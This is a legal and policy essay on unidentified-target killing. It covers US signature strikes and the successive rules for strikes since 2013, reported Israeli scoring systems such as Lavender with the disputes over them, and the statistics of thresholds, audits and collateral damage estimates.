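McClatchy obtained secret US intelligence reports that list unidentified dead as "other militants" and "foreign fighters". Some of these labels seem to have been based on very little evidence. Common Dreams cites a Washington Post report that described men as "probably" involved in cross-border attacks. The White House defended its policy to McClatchy by referring to its earlier public statements.

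Defenders of signature strikes can cite a US official's 2011 statement that the United States had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" in signature strikes as in personality strikes. But this comparison doesn't account for how many strikes of each kind there were. If, hypothetically, there were five signature strikes for every personality strike, personality strikes would have killed two and a half times as many wanted people per strike.

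### The US legal case

The US government claims that the country is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces". Congress authorised the use of force in September 2001, and later administrations have relied on that law in countries far from Afghanistan. The government argues that in an armed conflict a state may attack members of the enemy's armed group because of their status. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told a conference of international lawyers in March 2010 that people who are part of such a group are belligerents and therefore lawful targets. On this view, the US does not need to know the name of a man in al-Qaeda before attacking him, just as it does not need to know the name of an enemy infantryman.

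Much depends on which groups are in the conflict. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2012 that an associated force was an organised armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda against the United States or its coalition partners. When officials add a group to the list, all its members become targets at once. The Obama administration added the Somali group al-Shabaab, according to Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8*. McClatchy found that the people killed by strikes in Pakistan included suspected members of an extremist group that did not exist in September 2001.

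The United States also relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Heller argues that self-defence can answer the objection that a strike violates Pakistan's sovereignty, but not the objection that it violates the rights of the person killed. The killing needs a separate justification under the law of armed conflict or, outside an armed conflict, under the much stricter right to life in human-rights law. According to a UCLA International Institute (2013) report on a lecture he gave that April, Heller believes the United States does not seem to understand this distinction.

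US policy did combine the two justifications. The rules that Obama approved in 2013 required near certainty that a strike would not kill "non-combatants", but the definition excluded members of a belligerent party, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone "targetable in the exercise of national self-defense". If Heller is right, this last category let officials exclude people from the protected group for a reason irrelevant to whether they may be killed.

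### Heller's two questions about a signature

Heller examined about 14 signatures that the United States had reportedly used. For each, he asked whether the conduct would make a person a lawful target and whether there was enough evidence that the person was doing it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes. In the terms of Wolf's model, the first question is about legal qualification and the second about classification, so a lawyer who approves a signature in advance can answer the first but only part of the second.

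The signatures that Heller thought legally adequate included transporting weapons and being at a known al-Qaeda compound. Someone who takes weapons to fighters is helping them to fight. Heller added that carrying a gun is different, because nearly all men in Yemen are armed. A mainly residential compound qualifies only while it is in military use.

He held that three signatures could never justify a strike:

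- being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity;
- "consorting" with known militants;
- travelling as a group of armed men in trucks through an area that al-Qaeda controls.

The UCLA summary attributes the failure of these three signatures to a lack of evidence. *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (Heller, 2013) distinguishes signatures that are unlawful as a matter of law from those that need evidence the United States is unlikely to have, and these three seem to belong in the first group. Even conclusive evidence that a man is 25 and lives near a training camp would not show that he is a fighter. Men who meet known militants include the militants' brothers and creditors, and elders who have to negotiate with them. Armed men on a road in al-Qaeda's territory may be tribesmen who have no say in who controls it.

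A strike at Datta Khel in North Waziristan on 17 March 2011 shows what is wrong with the consorting signature. Villagers and the Pakistani government said the missiles had hit a meeting of elders about a dispute over a chromite mine, while unnamed US officials insisted the men were militants. Associated Press reporters who later interviewed villagers put the dead at 38 civilians and tribal police and four militants. So there probably were militants at the meeting, and an observer could have correctly reported that the civilians and police were consorting with them.

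The legality of the last group of criteria depends on how officials interpret the wording. "Facilitating" terrorism could mean guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory or supplying ammunition during fighting, all of which Heller accepted. It could also mean recruiting, raising money, spreading propaganda or giving fighters food and lodging, which help sustain a war but are not part of the fighting. A lawyer who approves "facilitators" as targets without saying which of these activities count leaves the analyst to decide who can lawfully be targeted.

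Evidence is the harder part, because a pattern is useful only if fighters show it much more often than other people do. If 5 per cent of the men in a district are fighters, and all the fighters and 95 per cent of the other men carry rifles, seeing a rifle raises the chance that a man is a fighter from 5 per cent to about 5.2. If one fighter in 20 is moving crates of rockets on a given day, and so is one other man in 1,000, perhaps because somebody forced him, a man moving rockets has about a 72 per cent chance of being a fighter. Moving rockets is a far better signature than carrying a rifle, but more than a quarter of the people it picks out are still not members of the group. Some of them may nevertheless be taking a direct part in hostilities.

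A signature based on the cargo people are handling is reliable only if the observer can identify that cargo. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the CIA's signatures were too lax, and that sceptics argued that men loading fertiliser might be bomb-makers or farmers.

Heller thought evidence that a target belonged to an armed group was often missing. To get it, analysts need to follow a man over time and combine what they see with intercepted calls and human sources. But signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-level militants, who are seldom investigated that thoroughly, in areas where he thought the United States was unlikely to have intercepts or sources. Reuters' reporting partly contradicts him. US officials said that in many cases the CIA could not have found militants without Pakistani spies and informants, and that Pakistani agents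 sometimes sat in US bases and helped to select targets. The quality of the evidence may therefore have depended on the informants' honesty, which had also been a problem for the Phoenix programme in Vietnam.

The US government has kept both its signatures and its evidence secret, which led to long court fights over disclosure. Heller could infer from documented mistakes that the evidence was sometimes too weak, but he could not measure how often.

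### Counting men of military age

In May 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several administration officials, that Obama had accepted a method of counting civilian deaths that in effect treated every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, since people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda man, were "probably up to no good". This reasoning closely resembles two of the signatures that Heller rejected.

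Readers of Heller's post on Opinio Juris urged caution because the report relied on unnamed officials' understanding of a document that nobody outside the government had seen. They added that the way staff count casualties after a strike may not be the test lawyers apply before it. Heller answered that people were entitled to take the officials at their word until the government disavowed them. According to Common Dreams, the White House denied in a May 2013 fact sheet that it considered all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. The denial left unclear how officials classified an unidentified man about whom they learned nothing more.

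A force that relies on signatures needs an accurate count of civilian deaths to find out whether they work, even though counting and targeting are separate steps. If strikes on one signature kill 100 men, 30 of them civilians, and later intelligence clears three of the 30, the reported method counts only those three as civilians. It gives the signature a precision of 97 per cent, when the real figure is 70. A lawyer reviewing the signature the following year sees a nearly perfect record and has no reason to change the signature. The method also reverses the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1).

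### The argument from ordinary war

Defenders of signature strikes reply that armies have always attacked people they could not identify. A gunner who shells a trench can verify that his target is lawful without knowing who is in it, and by that standard a strike on a named person looks unusual. When Heller's draft appeared, Lawfare noted that he did not reject signature strikes altogether.

The reply shows that a strike is not unlawful merely because the people targeted are unidentified, but it gives less support to the CIA's strikes in Waziristan. The gunner can rely on the trench and the uniforms because very few civilians wear the uniform or live in the trench. Signatures such as armed men in trucks do not rule out civilians as reliably. Al-Qaeda can be blamed for this because its fighters hide among civilians, but under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release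 the other from its duties towards civilians.

US officials and the ICRC also disagree about who belongs to the enemy group. The ICRC counts only people whose continuing function is to fight. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, noted in a 2010 report that supplying food or shelter, economic support and propaganda had traditionally not counted as direct participation. US officials have taken a broader view of membership, as they did with the Afghan drug workers. The difference matters because, by the US government's own figures, about nine in ten of the dead were low-level, so a great many strikes may be lawful under one definition and unlawful under the other.

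Alston defined a targeted killing as deliberate lethal force against a specific individual (Bachman and Holland, *Lethal sterility*). In *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices*, Heyns and Knuckey (2013) ask what happens to international law when states single out individuals in advance and kill them in other countries without accountability. Signature strikes fit neither description well, because the attackers have not singled out an individual, but the worry about accountability applies to them with more force. When a state names its target, outsiders can at least ask whether he was who the state thought he was and whether he died.

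### Rules for strikes outside war zones since 2013

Under Obama, Trump and Biden, the White House wrote successive sets of rules for strikes on suspected terrorists away from the main battlefields. Each set changed the balance between targeting named people and targeting people who met certain criteria.

The Obama White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required officials to approve each "high-value terrorist" individually when the person's identity was known. The person had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. An agency compiled a profile of the person, including gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and its general counsel reviewed whether the killing would be legal. Government lawyers then consulted one another, and senior officials from several departments considered the case. The head of the agency could approve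 the strike only if the department heads agreed unanimously and the president had been told. Otherwise, or if the person was American, the president decided. Officials had to review the names every year.

A separate section of the guidance covered other terrorist targets. Under it, the agency proposed an operational plan that listed the "types of targets" it wanted to attack and explained why it needed to go beyond named people. Lawyers reviewed the plan and the president approved it. The agency then nominated specific targets under its own internal procedure, so the White House approved the criterion and left the agency to apply it. The published examples are vehicle bombs and explosives stores, which are military by nature, but redactions hide whatever else the section may have allowed. The guidance also required agencies to use all reasonably available resources to find out who a target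 was.

Officials reportedly cut back signature strikes in 2013, but the guidance did not clearly forbid them. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) says that even after the guidance was released, it was still unclear what kind of intelligence a strike required. "Near certainty" that a lawful target is present is a high standard of proof, but officials decided in secret what they had to prove.

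In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound in the Afghan–Pakistani border region killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no reason to think hostages were there, and acknowledged that the operation had not targeted a particular person. Analysts seem to have identified the compound correctly but were wrong about who was inside. Approving al-Qaeda compounds as a type of target could not have settled who was in this one.

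The guidance did not apply in any place the president called an "area of active hostilities". The Obama administration exempted Libya from its limits, and in 2017 Trump did the same for three parts of Yemen. Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints* attributes a dramatic escalation of US strikes in Yemen to Trump's decision.

Later in 2017 Trump replaced the guidance everywhere with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies sought approval for "operating principles", which could cover "a persistent campaign of direct action" as well as a single operation. A proposal had to state the expected pace of strikes and who would approve them, but it did not have to separate high-value targets from the rest. An agency could therefore obtain one legal review for a whole campaign without naming anyone.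 The target had to belong to a group that the United States could lawfully attack, and strikes still required near certainty that non-combatants would not die.

Trump's principles also allowed variations by country. After Biden suspended them on his first day in office, the New York Times reported that some countries' versions had kept the "near certainty" standard only for women and children and lowered it to "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. If that is right, the written rules had come to include a milder form of the assumption about military-age men that the White House had denied in 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued for the text, said that Trump had stripped down "even the minimal safeguards" of the Obama rules, ABC 17 News reported.

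Biden replaced the earlier rules in October 2022 with the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which again made strikes on named people the norm. The president approved each name, and a strike on anyone else needed a formal exception with its own legal review. He could grant exceptions in advance as part of a plan for a whole country, so agencies could still request approval for a type of target. According to Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action*, the memorandum did not apply in Iraq and Syria, or to strikes in defence of US forces. In those cases commanders could still apply a criterion, such as imminent danger to troops, without asking Washington.

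| Rules | Named person | Person or object without a name | Report after the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | Head of the agency, or the president if officials disagree or the target is American | President approves types of target, agency picks the targets | Within 48 hours, with the reasons why the strike met the criteria |
| 2017 principles | May fall under the approval for a campaign | Same approval as for a named person | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign |
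| 2022 memorandum | President | President, by an exception that a country plan may contain | Within 48 hours, then a formal report in seven days, with the number and identities of casualties |
| 2025 directive | Reportedly commanders | Reportedly commanders | Not public |

The reporting duties in the last column matter because they are how anyone in government would learn that a signature was identifying the wrong people. The 2013 guidance required an agency to explain after each strike why the target had met the criteria. Judging by its unredacted parts, the 2017 text required an agency only to describe the operations, any collateral damage and whether the operations had achieved their aims, and the agency could wait until the end of a campaign to do so.

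### The loosening of 2025

In February 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met US Africa Command leaders in Germany and signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News reported the directive, citing unnamed officials, and Hegseth confirmed the story by posting "Correct". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025), commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington and could target people below the senior leaders on whom Biden's strikes had usually focused.

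The officials' accounts leave the new criterion unclear. One told Air Force Times (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*) that high-ranking officers could fire without White House approval as long as the targets already had official terrorist designations. If that means designated individuals, a list of names still limits the strikes. If it means anyone who belongs to a designated group, the designation works like a declaration that a force is hostile, and the officer decides who the members are. The State Department can also designate a group that is not in an armed conflict with the United States, so a designation is not a finding under the law of armed conflict.

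Lamothe collected reactions from former soldiers in *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say*. Wes Bryant, who then worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, said that strikes had been held up at "chokepoints" and that senior commanders could respond faster. Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called some of the change a necessary correction after too much micromanagement, but warned against going to the other extreme. Jason Dempsey, a former Army officer, doubted that killing more people would help, since even precise strikes make enemies.

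Their disagreement is mostly about speed and strategy. Legally, a commander's approval can be as good as a president's, and perhaps better informed, if someone such as a brigade's lawyer still checks the evidence on each person. However, in the same month Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he wanted the best possible lawyers and no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argues that the removals undermined legal oversight of combat operations.

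By late 2026 the administration had not published the directive, and it was unclear whether commands outside Africa worked under the same terms. Sterman's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (2026) describes reports of renewed US drone strikes on al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen despite official denials, so outsiders could not be sure that a campaign existed, let alone which criteria it used. AP's *Trump’s new counterterrorism strategy makes targeting Western Hemisphere cartels the top priority* (2026) reports that the strategy, which Trump approved in May 2026, put the hemisphere's drug cartels first. By then US forces had spent eight months attacking boats that they said carried drugs.

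## Score thresholds in Israel's reported targeting systems

The CIA's signatures were short descriptions of behaviour, such as moving weapons, that someone could look for on a video feed. Software can instead combine hundreds of weaker signs into one score for each person, and the criterion is then a threshold for that score. The most detailed public account of such a threshold concerns Israel's war in Gaza, and the Israeli military rejects most of it.

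### What the officers told +972

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) on 3 April 2024. The article relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that produced targets.

By their account, the army first widened the class of people it would attack. In earlier wars it had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had gathered evidence on each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for such strikes, whatever his rank. But Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it had no files on most of them.

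Lavender reportedly rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Abraham reports that the system marked up to 37,000 people at its peak, and the number changed with the threshold. A senior officer whom he calls B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-scoring targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, B. said, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers as potential targets.

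About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that about 90 per cent of the selections were correct, and the army gave officers general permission to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior members, the officers checked only that the target was a man, usually from his voice, because they assumed the armed wings had no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person. A strike still needed a check on civilian harm, though the sources said a preset allowance largely governed that check. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

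If the reporting is accurate, the Israeli army approved a method once, based on one sample, and still checked each person, but that check could not catch most of the method's mistakes.

The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior members stopped after the first week or two, which is about when the general permission is supposed to have begun. Another said the army added tens of thousands of names to the tracking software a few weeks into the war. The report does not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, although B. spoke of thousands.

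### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using software in this way. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

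In June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a fuller description, last updated on 19 October 2026. It says that a trained analyst identifies each target under binding procedures and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. Nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender. The procedures also forbid strikes "on a category basis" without an individual assessment of each one, so the IDF denies criteria-level approval.

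The same description covers the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which combines separate sets of data to suggest buildings and other objects for an analyst to study. The analyst must examine the basis for a suggestion before calling anything a target. The army first used the system in operations in 2021. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts meant to build up a bank of targets before a war. The Gospel reportedly let them do this much faster. Its suggestions raise the same problem of doubt as Lavender's, although an analyst can at least look at a building.

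Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the press account with the Israeli reply. The two are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the IDF mainly describes its procedures, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF says its legal policy on who may be attacked did not change, which can be true even if the army began attacking junior members it had previously left alone.

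The denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the anonymous officers' claim that Israel scored people and used a cut-off, but the claim that officers stopped checking depends on the anonymous officers alone.

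RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them, but that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) called Lavender's ratings problematic and risky. Its sources included personal data on Gaza residents that the military had put online, apparently by mistake.

### The film and the rebuttal of 2026

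The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff describe the air war. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), much of the film's reporting had already appeared in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. This limits how far the film can corroborate the 2024 article. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* adds that the 24 people discuss different subjects, so their number does not show that all 24 support any one claim. It also faults the filmmakers for not asking the IDF to respond before release.

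Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reported that the IDF responded on 1 October, denying that it let AI select targets or ignored the results of strikes. In JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the military argues that the interviewees knew "only limited, initial stages" and that the film largely left out the planners, legal advisers and commanders involved in later stages. It also said it had reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war.

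The intelligence officers interviewed worked at the stage where the army decides that a man belongs to Hamas, and they may well not have seen what lawyers later did with the files. A legal adviser who receives a file marked "Hamas operative" can question the weapon, the timing and the expected civilian deaths, but can't tell whether the label is right unless the file contains the intelligence behind it.

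### What goes into a score

A score like Lavender's combines what Wolf calls proxy features, which are evidence that someone is a lawful target but do not make him one. A uniform is such a strong proxy that armies in ordinary wars can almost ignore the exceptions. Hamas fighters mostly wore nothing that distinguished them from civilians, so no single proxy was good enough.

A composite proxy feature combines many weak signs. In Wolf's example there are ten, and a person who shows only one is barely more likely than anyone else to belong to the target class. Someone who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to it. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which sign is missing. Some signs count against membership. Being female, for example, might cut the probability to 0.1 per cent.

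The signs Lavender used are not public. The best indication is a 2021 book on human-machine teams, whose pseudonymous author +972 identified as the commander of Unit 8200. The book does not mention Lavender, but its examples of such signs include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

Frequent changes of address, the last of these signs, can stop being a useful proxy during a war. If 30 per cent of members and 3 per cent of other people change address often in peacetime, the sign is ten times as common among members. If bombing then drives nine-tenths of both groups from their homes, the sign no longer distinguishes members from other people, but software trained before the displacement would still add points for it.

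The training data also affect what a score means. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from people already identified as members and a much larger group whose membership is undecided, with no confirmed list of non-members. Its scores therefore rank people, but a score of 80 need not mean an 80 per cent chance of membership. Converting scores to probabilities requires a separate estimate of how many members the population contains.

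A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. From these mistaken labels, the software would have learned to flag people who communicate like civil defence workers.

### Average and marginal certainty

Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the target class. Suppose a force flags 30,000 people, of whom 27,000 are members of group X. The precision of its list is 90 per cent. The commander wants more targets, so staff lower the threshold and add 10,000 people, 5,000 of them members. The list now contains 40,000 people, of whom 32,000 are members, and its precision has fallen to 80 per cent.

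The fall from 90 to 80 percent comes entirely from the 10,000 people added to the list. The 30,000 who were already on it are no more or less likely to be members than before. The commander has gained 5,000 members and 5,000 people who are not members, which raises the number of wrong entries from 3,000 to 8,000.

The original list has a milder form of the same problem, because 90 per cent was itself an average. The scores and shares below are invented to fit the example.

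| Score | People | Members | Share who are members | Precision of the whole list if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 15,000 | 14,700 | 98% | 98% |
| 80 to 89 | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% | 94% |
| 75 to 79 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 72% | 90% |
| 65 to 74 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 80% |

An officer who knows that the list is 90 per cent accurate will overestimate the chance that a man with a score of 76 is a member, because the chance at that score is 72 per cent. The average overstates the chance of membership for everyone near the threshold, and those are the people whom a change in the threshold adds or removes.

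The pressure is usually to lower the threshold. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay for +972, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

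There are also military reasons for a low threshold. Wolf imagines a threshold so strict that 99 per cent of the people it selects are targets, but half of all real targets are missed because they do not show every sign. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also puts more civilians on the list. Wolf treats this as a choice commanders have to make by weighing the two numbers. They can do that only if they have those numbers for the people a lower threshold adds.

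The phrase "false-positive rate" can also mislead a lawyer. It can mean the share of non-members whom the software flags or the share of flagged people who are not members, and Wolf uses it both ways. Suppose group X has 40,000 members in a population of 2.3 million, and 3,000 of the 30,000 people on the list are not members. The software has then wrongly flagged about one non-member in 750, or 0.13 per cent. A lawyer who hears that figure may think the list is nearly perfect, when one entry in ten is wrong.

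### What a sample audit proves

A sample audit reportedly persuaded the Israeli army to rely on Lavender. Suppose auditors draw 300 names at random from the hypothetical list of 30,000 and find 270 correct. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 3.4 percentage points. So the list probably has a true precision between 86.6 and 93.4 per cent and contains about 2,000 to 4,000 people who are not members. Ranges calculated this way include the true figure about 19 times in 20.

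An audit of 300 cases is good evidence even though 300 is a small part of 30,000, but it answers only a narrow question. About 50 of the 300 would come from the lowest band, with scores of 75 to 79, and the margin of error on 50 cases is around 12 percentage points. The audit gives no information about people who score between 65 and 74, because none of them was on the list. If staff later lower the threshold, they need a new sample from the people they have just added.

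The result also depends on who was sampled and when. A sample from the second week of the war reflects how people lived then. After months of displacement, with families sharing and swapping phones, the same score may belong to quite different people.

Auditors also make mistakes. If the list's true precision is 85 per cent, and the auditors recognise every member but wrongly confirm a third of the non-members because the misleading phone records that raised their scores are also in the files the auditors read, they will report a precision of 90 per cent. An audit is much more useful if the auditors have evidence that the software did not use and do not know anyone's score.

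The accuracy figure also depends on what "member" means. Abraham reports that the sample found 90 per cent accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and ran its ministries, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. If 45 of the 270 people the hypothetical auditors confirmed were civil servants, only 225 of the 300, or 75 per cent, were fighters. The IDF's own definition of a lawful target covers members of the military wing and people who take a direct part in hostilities, so affiliation alone would not be enough.

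Finally, the audit covers only the names on the list, and someone still has to connect each name to a phone and the phone to a house. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. If nine names in ten are right and nine phones in ten are still with their owners, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, only 81 per cent of the strikes would be aimed at a member.

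The 10 per cent figure therefore supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. According to a post for the Lieber Institute, thousands of civilians may have been misidentified, given at least 37,000 recommendations. The warning is fair, but 37,000 was the peak number under whatever threshold then applied, and the sample behind the 10 per cent figure may have come from a stricter one. If so, the true number of wrong entries would be higher than 3,700. That number would still not show how many civilians were attacked by mistake, which nobody outside the army knows.

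### How sure the attacker must be

No treaty sets a percentage, and neither does Schmitt's flexible test, Quéguiner's stricter demand that the commander be convinced, or the Galić judges' standard of reasonable belief. Corn's sliding scale would at least require more evidence about people who, like most Hamas members, do not look like soldiers.

Wolf asks what probability is enough but does not name one. He says that using a method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its error rate is extremely high and the human reviewers don't correct it. Below that level, his test is whether a further precaution is feasible. Halving an error rate of two in ten does far more for civilians than halving a rate of one in a hundred, so a force with a poor method has to accept more delay to improve it.

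None of these positions would allow an attack on someone in the band between 65 and 74 on the score alone. If a man has a one in two chance of being a civilian, there is doubt about his status in any ordinary sense, and Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian. Even Britain's reading, under which only substantial doubt counts, would seem to protect him. The list's average precision doesn't change this, because the presumption protects each person individually. At 72 per cent precision, an attack would still fail Quéguiner's test and might also fail Schmitt's more flexible one. At 98 per cent, the remaining doubt is smaller than soldiers often have about someone they see in the dark, although Quéguiner would still want to know what the man does.

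Ben Daniel argues that because the law is applied to attacks one at a time, it cannot account for the effects of software producing targets by the thousand. The argument has some force. A commander who approves 30,000 names at 90 per cent accuracy can say that each man is probably a fighter, while knowing that about 3,000 of them are not. But human analysts who are right nine times in ten would leave the commander in the same position. Knowing that some targets must be wrong cannot be enough to make a method unlawful, or no large air campaign would be lawful. That knowledge does, though, make it much harder to claim that further checking was pointless.

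Whether further checking was feasible depends on how many hours it would have taken. Checking 30,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 167 hours. At two hours each, it takes 60,000 hours, which 200 analysts working 60 hours a week could finish in five weeks. That is slow for an army that wants to strike in the first two weeks, but possible for one whose targeting directorate had hundreds of people, in a war that lasted two years.

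If civilian lives are weighed against military harm, a target's low rank is a reason for a longer check, although one of Abraham's sources defended the short check by saying that officers should not spend time on junior militants. A mistaken listing leads to as many civilian deaths whether the army was looking for a private or a general, and letting a private escape for a week harms the army much less. Files on junior men are also likely to be thinner, so there are more mistakes for a check to find.

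A proper review can greatly improve the accuracy of even the weakest band. Suppose analysts look for evidence unrelated to the score and find it for nine in ten members and one in ten non-members. Of the 10,000 people in the band, half of them members, 4,500 members and 500 others pass, so the shorter list is 90 per cent accurate. This is roughly how the IDF describes its system, with the database as a starting point for an analyst. A low threshold would then mainly waste analysts' time. Checking only that the target is a man improves accuracy far less. If 300 of the 3,000 wrong entries on the original list are women, the check removes them and raises accuracy from 90 per cent to about 91.

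### What a lawyer clearing a threshold would need to see

A lawyer who approves targeting "everyone above 75" on a score is also approving an error rate for particular people in a particular place. The lawyer should at least ask for the accuracy figure for the whole list.

| What the lawyer needs | Why it matters | What +972's sources said of Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of "member" behind the training data and the audit | It has to match the people whom the law allows the force to attack | Trainers used the term loosely, and the audit tested affiliation |
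| Precision among people just above the threshold | The average hides them | One figure of about 90 per cent for the sample |
| The evidence that auditors used | Rereading the same data repeats its mistakes | Intelligence staff checked the sample by hand |
| The changes that end the approval | An audit covers one threshold, place and period | The threshold kept moving |
| The share of wrong entries that reviewers catch | It shows whether the human check works | Reviewers checked only the target's sex |
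| The error rate in matching people to phones and houses | A correct name can lead to the wrong man | Phones often changed hands |

A force can measure the fifth item with little effort. Staff slip files on people known to be civilians into the reviewers' queue, with high scores attached, and record the share that the reviewers reject. Wolf calls this share the detection rate. It depends on how much time the reviewers have, what they can see and how far they trust the software. Reviewers who listen only for a man's voice would approve every male civilian in the test as a target.

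The same measurement would do much to settle the dispute over Lavender. If Israeli analysts examined each person independently, as the IDF says, they should have rejected many of the people the database flagged, and there should be records of why. If they accepted nearly all of them, planted files would show whether the data were that good or the analysts had stopped checking.

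## Setting acceptable civilian deaths in advance

Even when an army has identified its target correctly, the proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated from that particular attack.

Approving criteria in advance settles less about proportionality than about any other question in the law of targeting. Even for a tank, which is nearly always a military objective, proportionality depends on where it is standing, who lives there, which weapon the attacking crew has and how much losing the tank would weaken the enemy that day. Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit of measurement.

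Planners can at least estimate one side of the comparison beforehand, because casualties can be counted.

### How US staff estimate casualties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a publicly released instruction, sets out the US method. Analysts work through up to five levels. They draw a circle around the target, with a radius that depends on the weapon. At the first three levels, someone standing unprotected outside the circle should have less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. The analysts then look for civilian buildings or gatherings inside the circle. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise they move up a level, which usually means a smaller circle and tighter restrictions, such as a guided bomb with a delayed fuse that bursts underground.

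If civilians are still inside the circle after four levels, the analysts estimate the casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if the inner half of the circle reaches the building and 0.25 if only the outer half does. Suppose a house of 2,000 square feet lies wholly inside the circle, and the population table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The estimate is ten casualties at night and four by day. If planners shift the aim point so that only the outer half of the circle covers the house, the night figure falls to 2.5, which they round up to three.

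These figures include people badly hurt as well as people killed. The instruction forbids analysts from presenting them as a precise "casualty count". The figures leave out passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction and secondary explosions. According to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target. The estimates can't correct for this, because they cover civilians near the target and leave out any civilian whom analysts have mistaken for a fighter.

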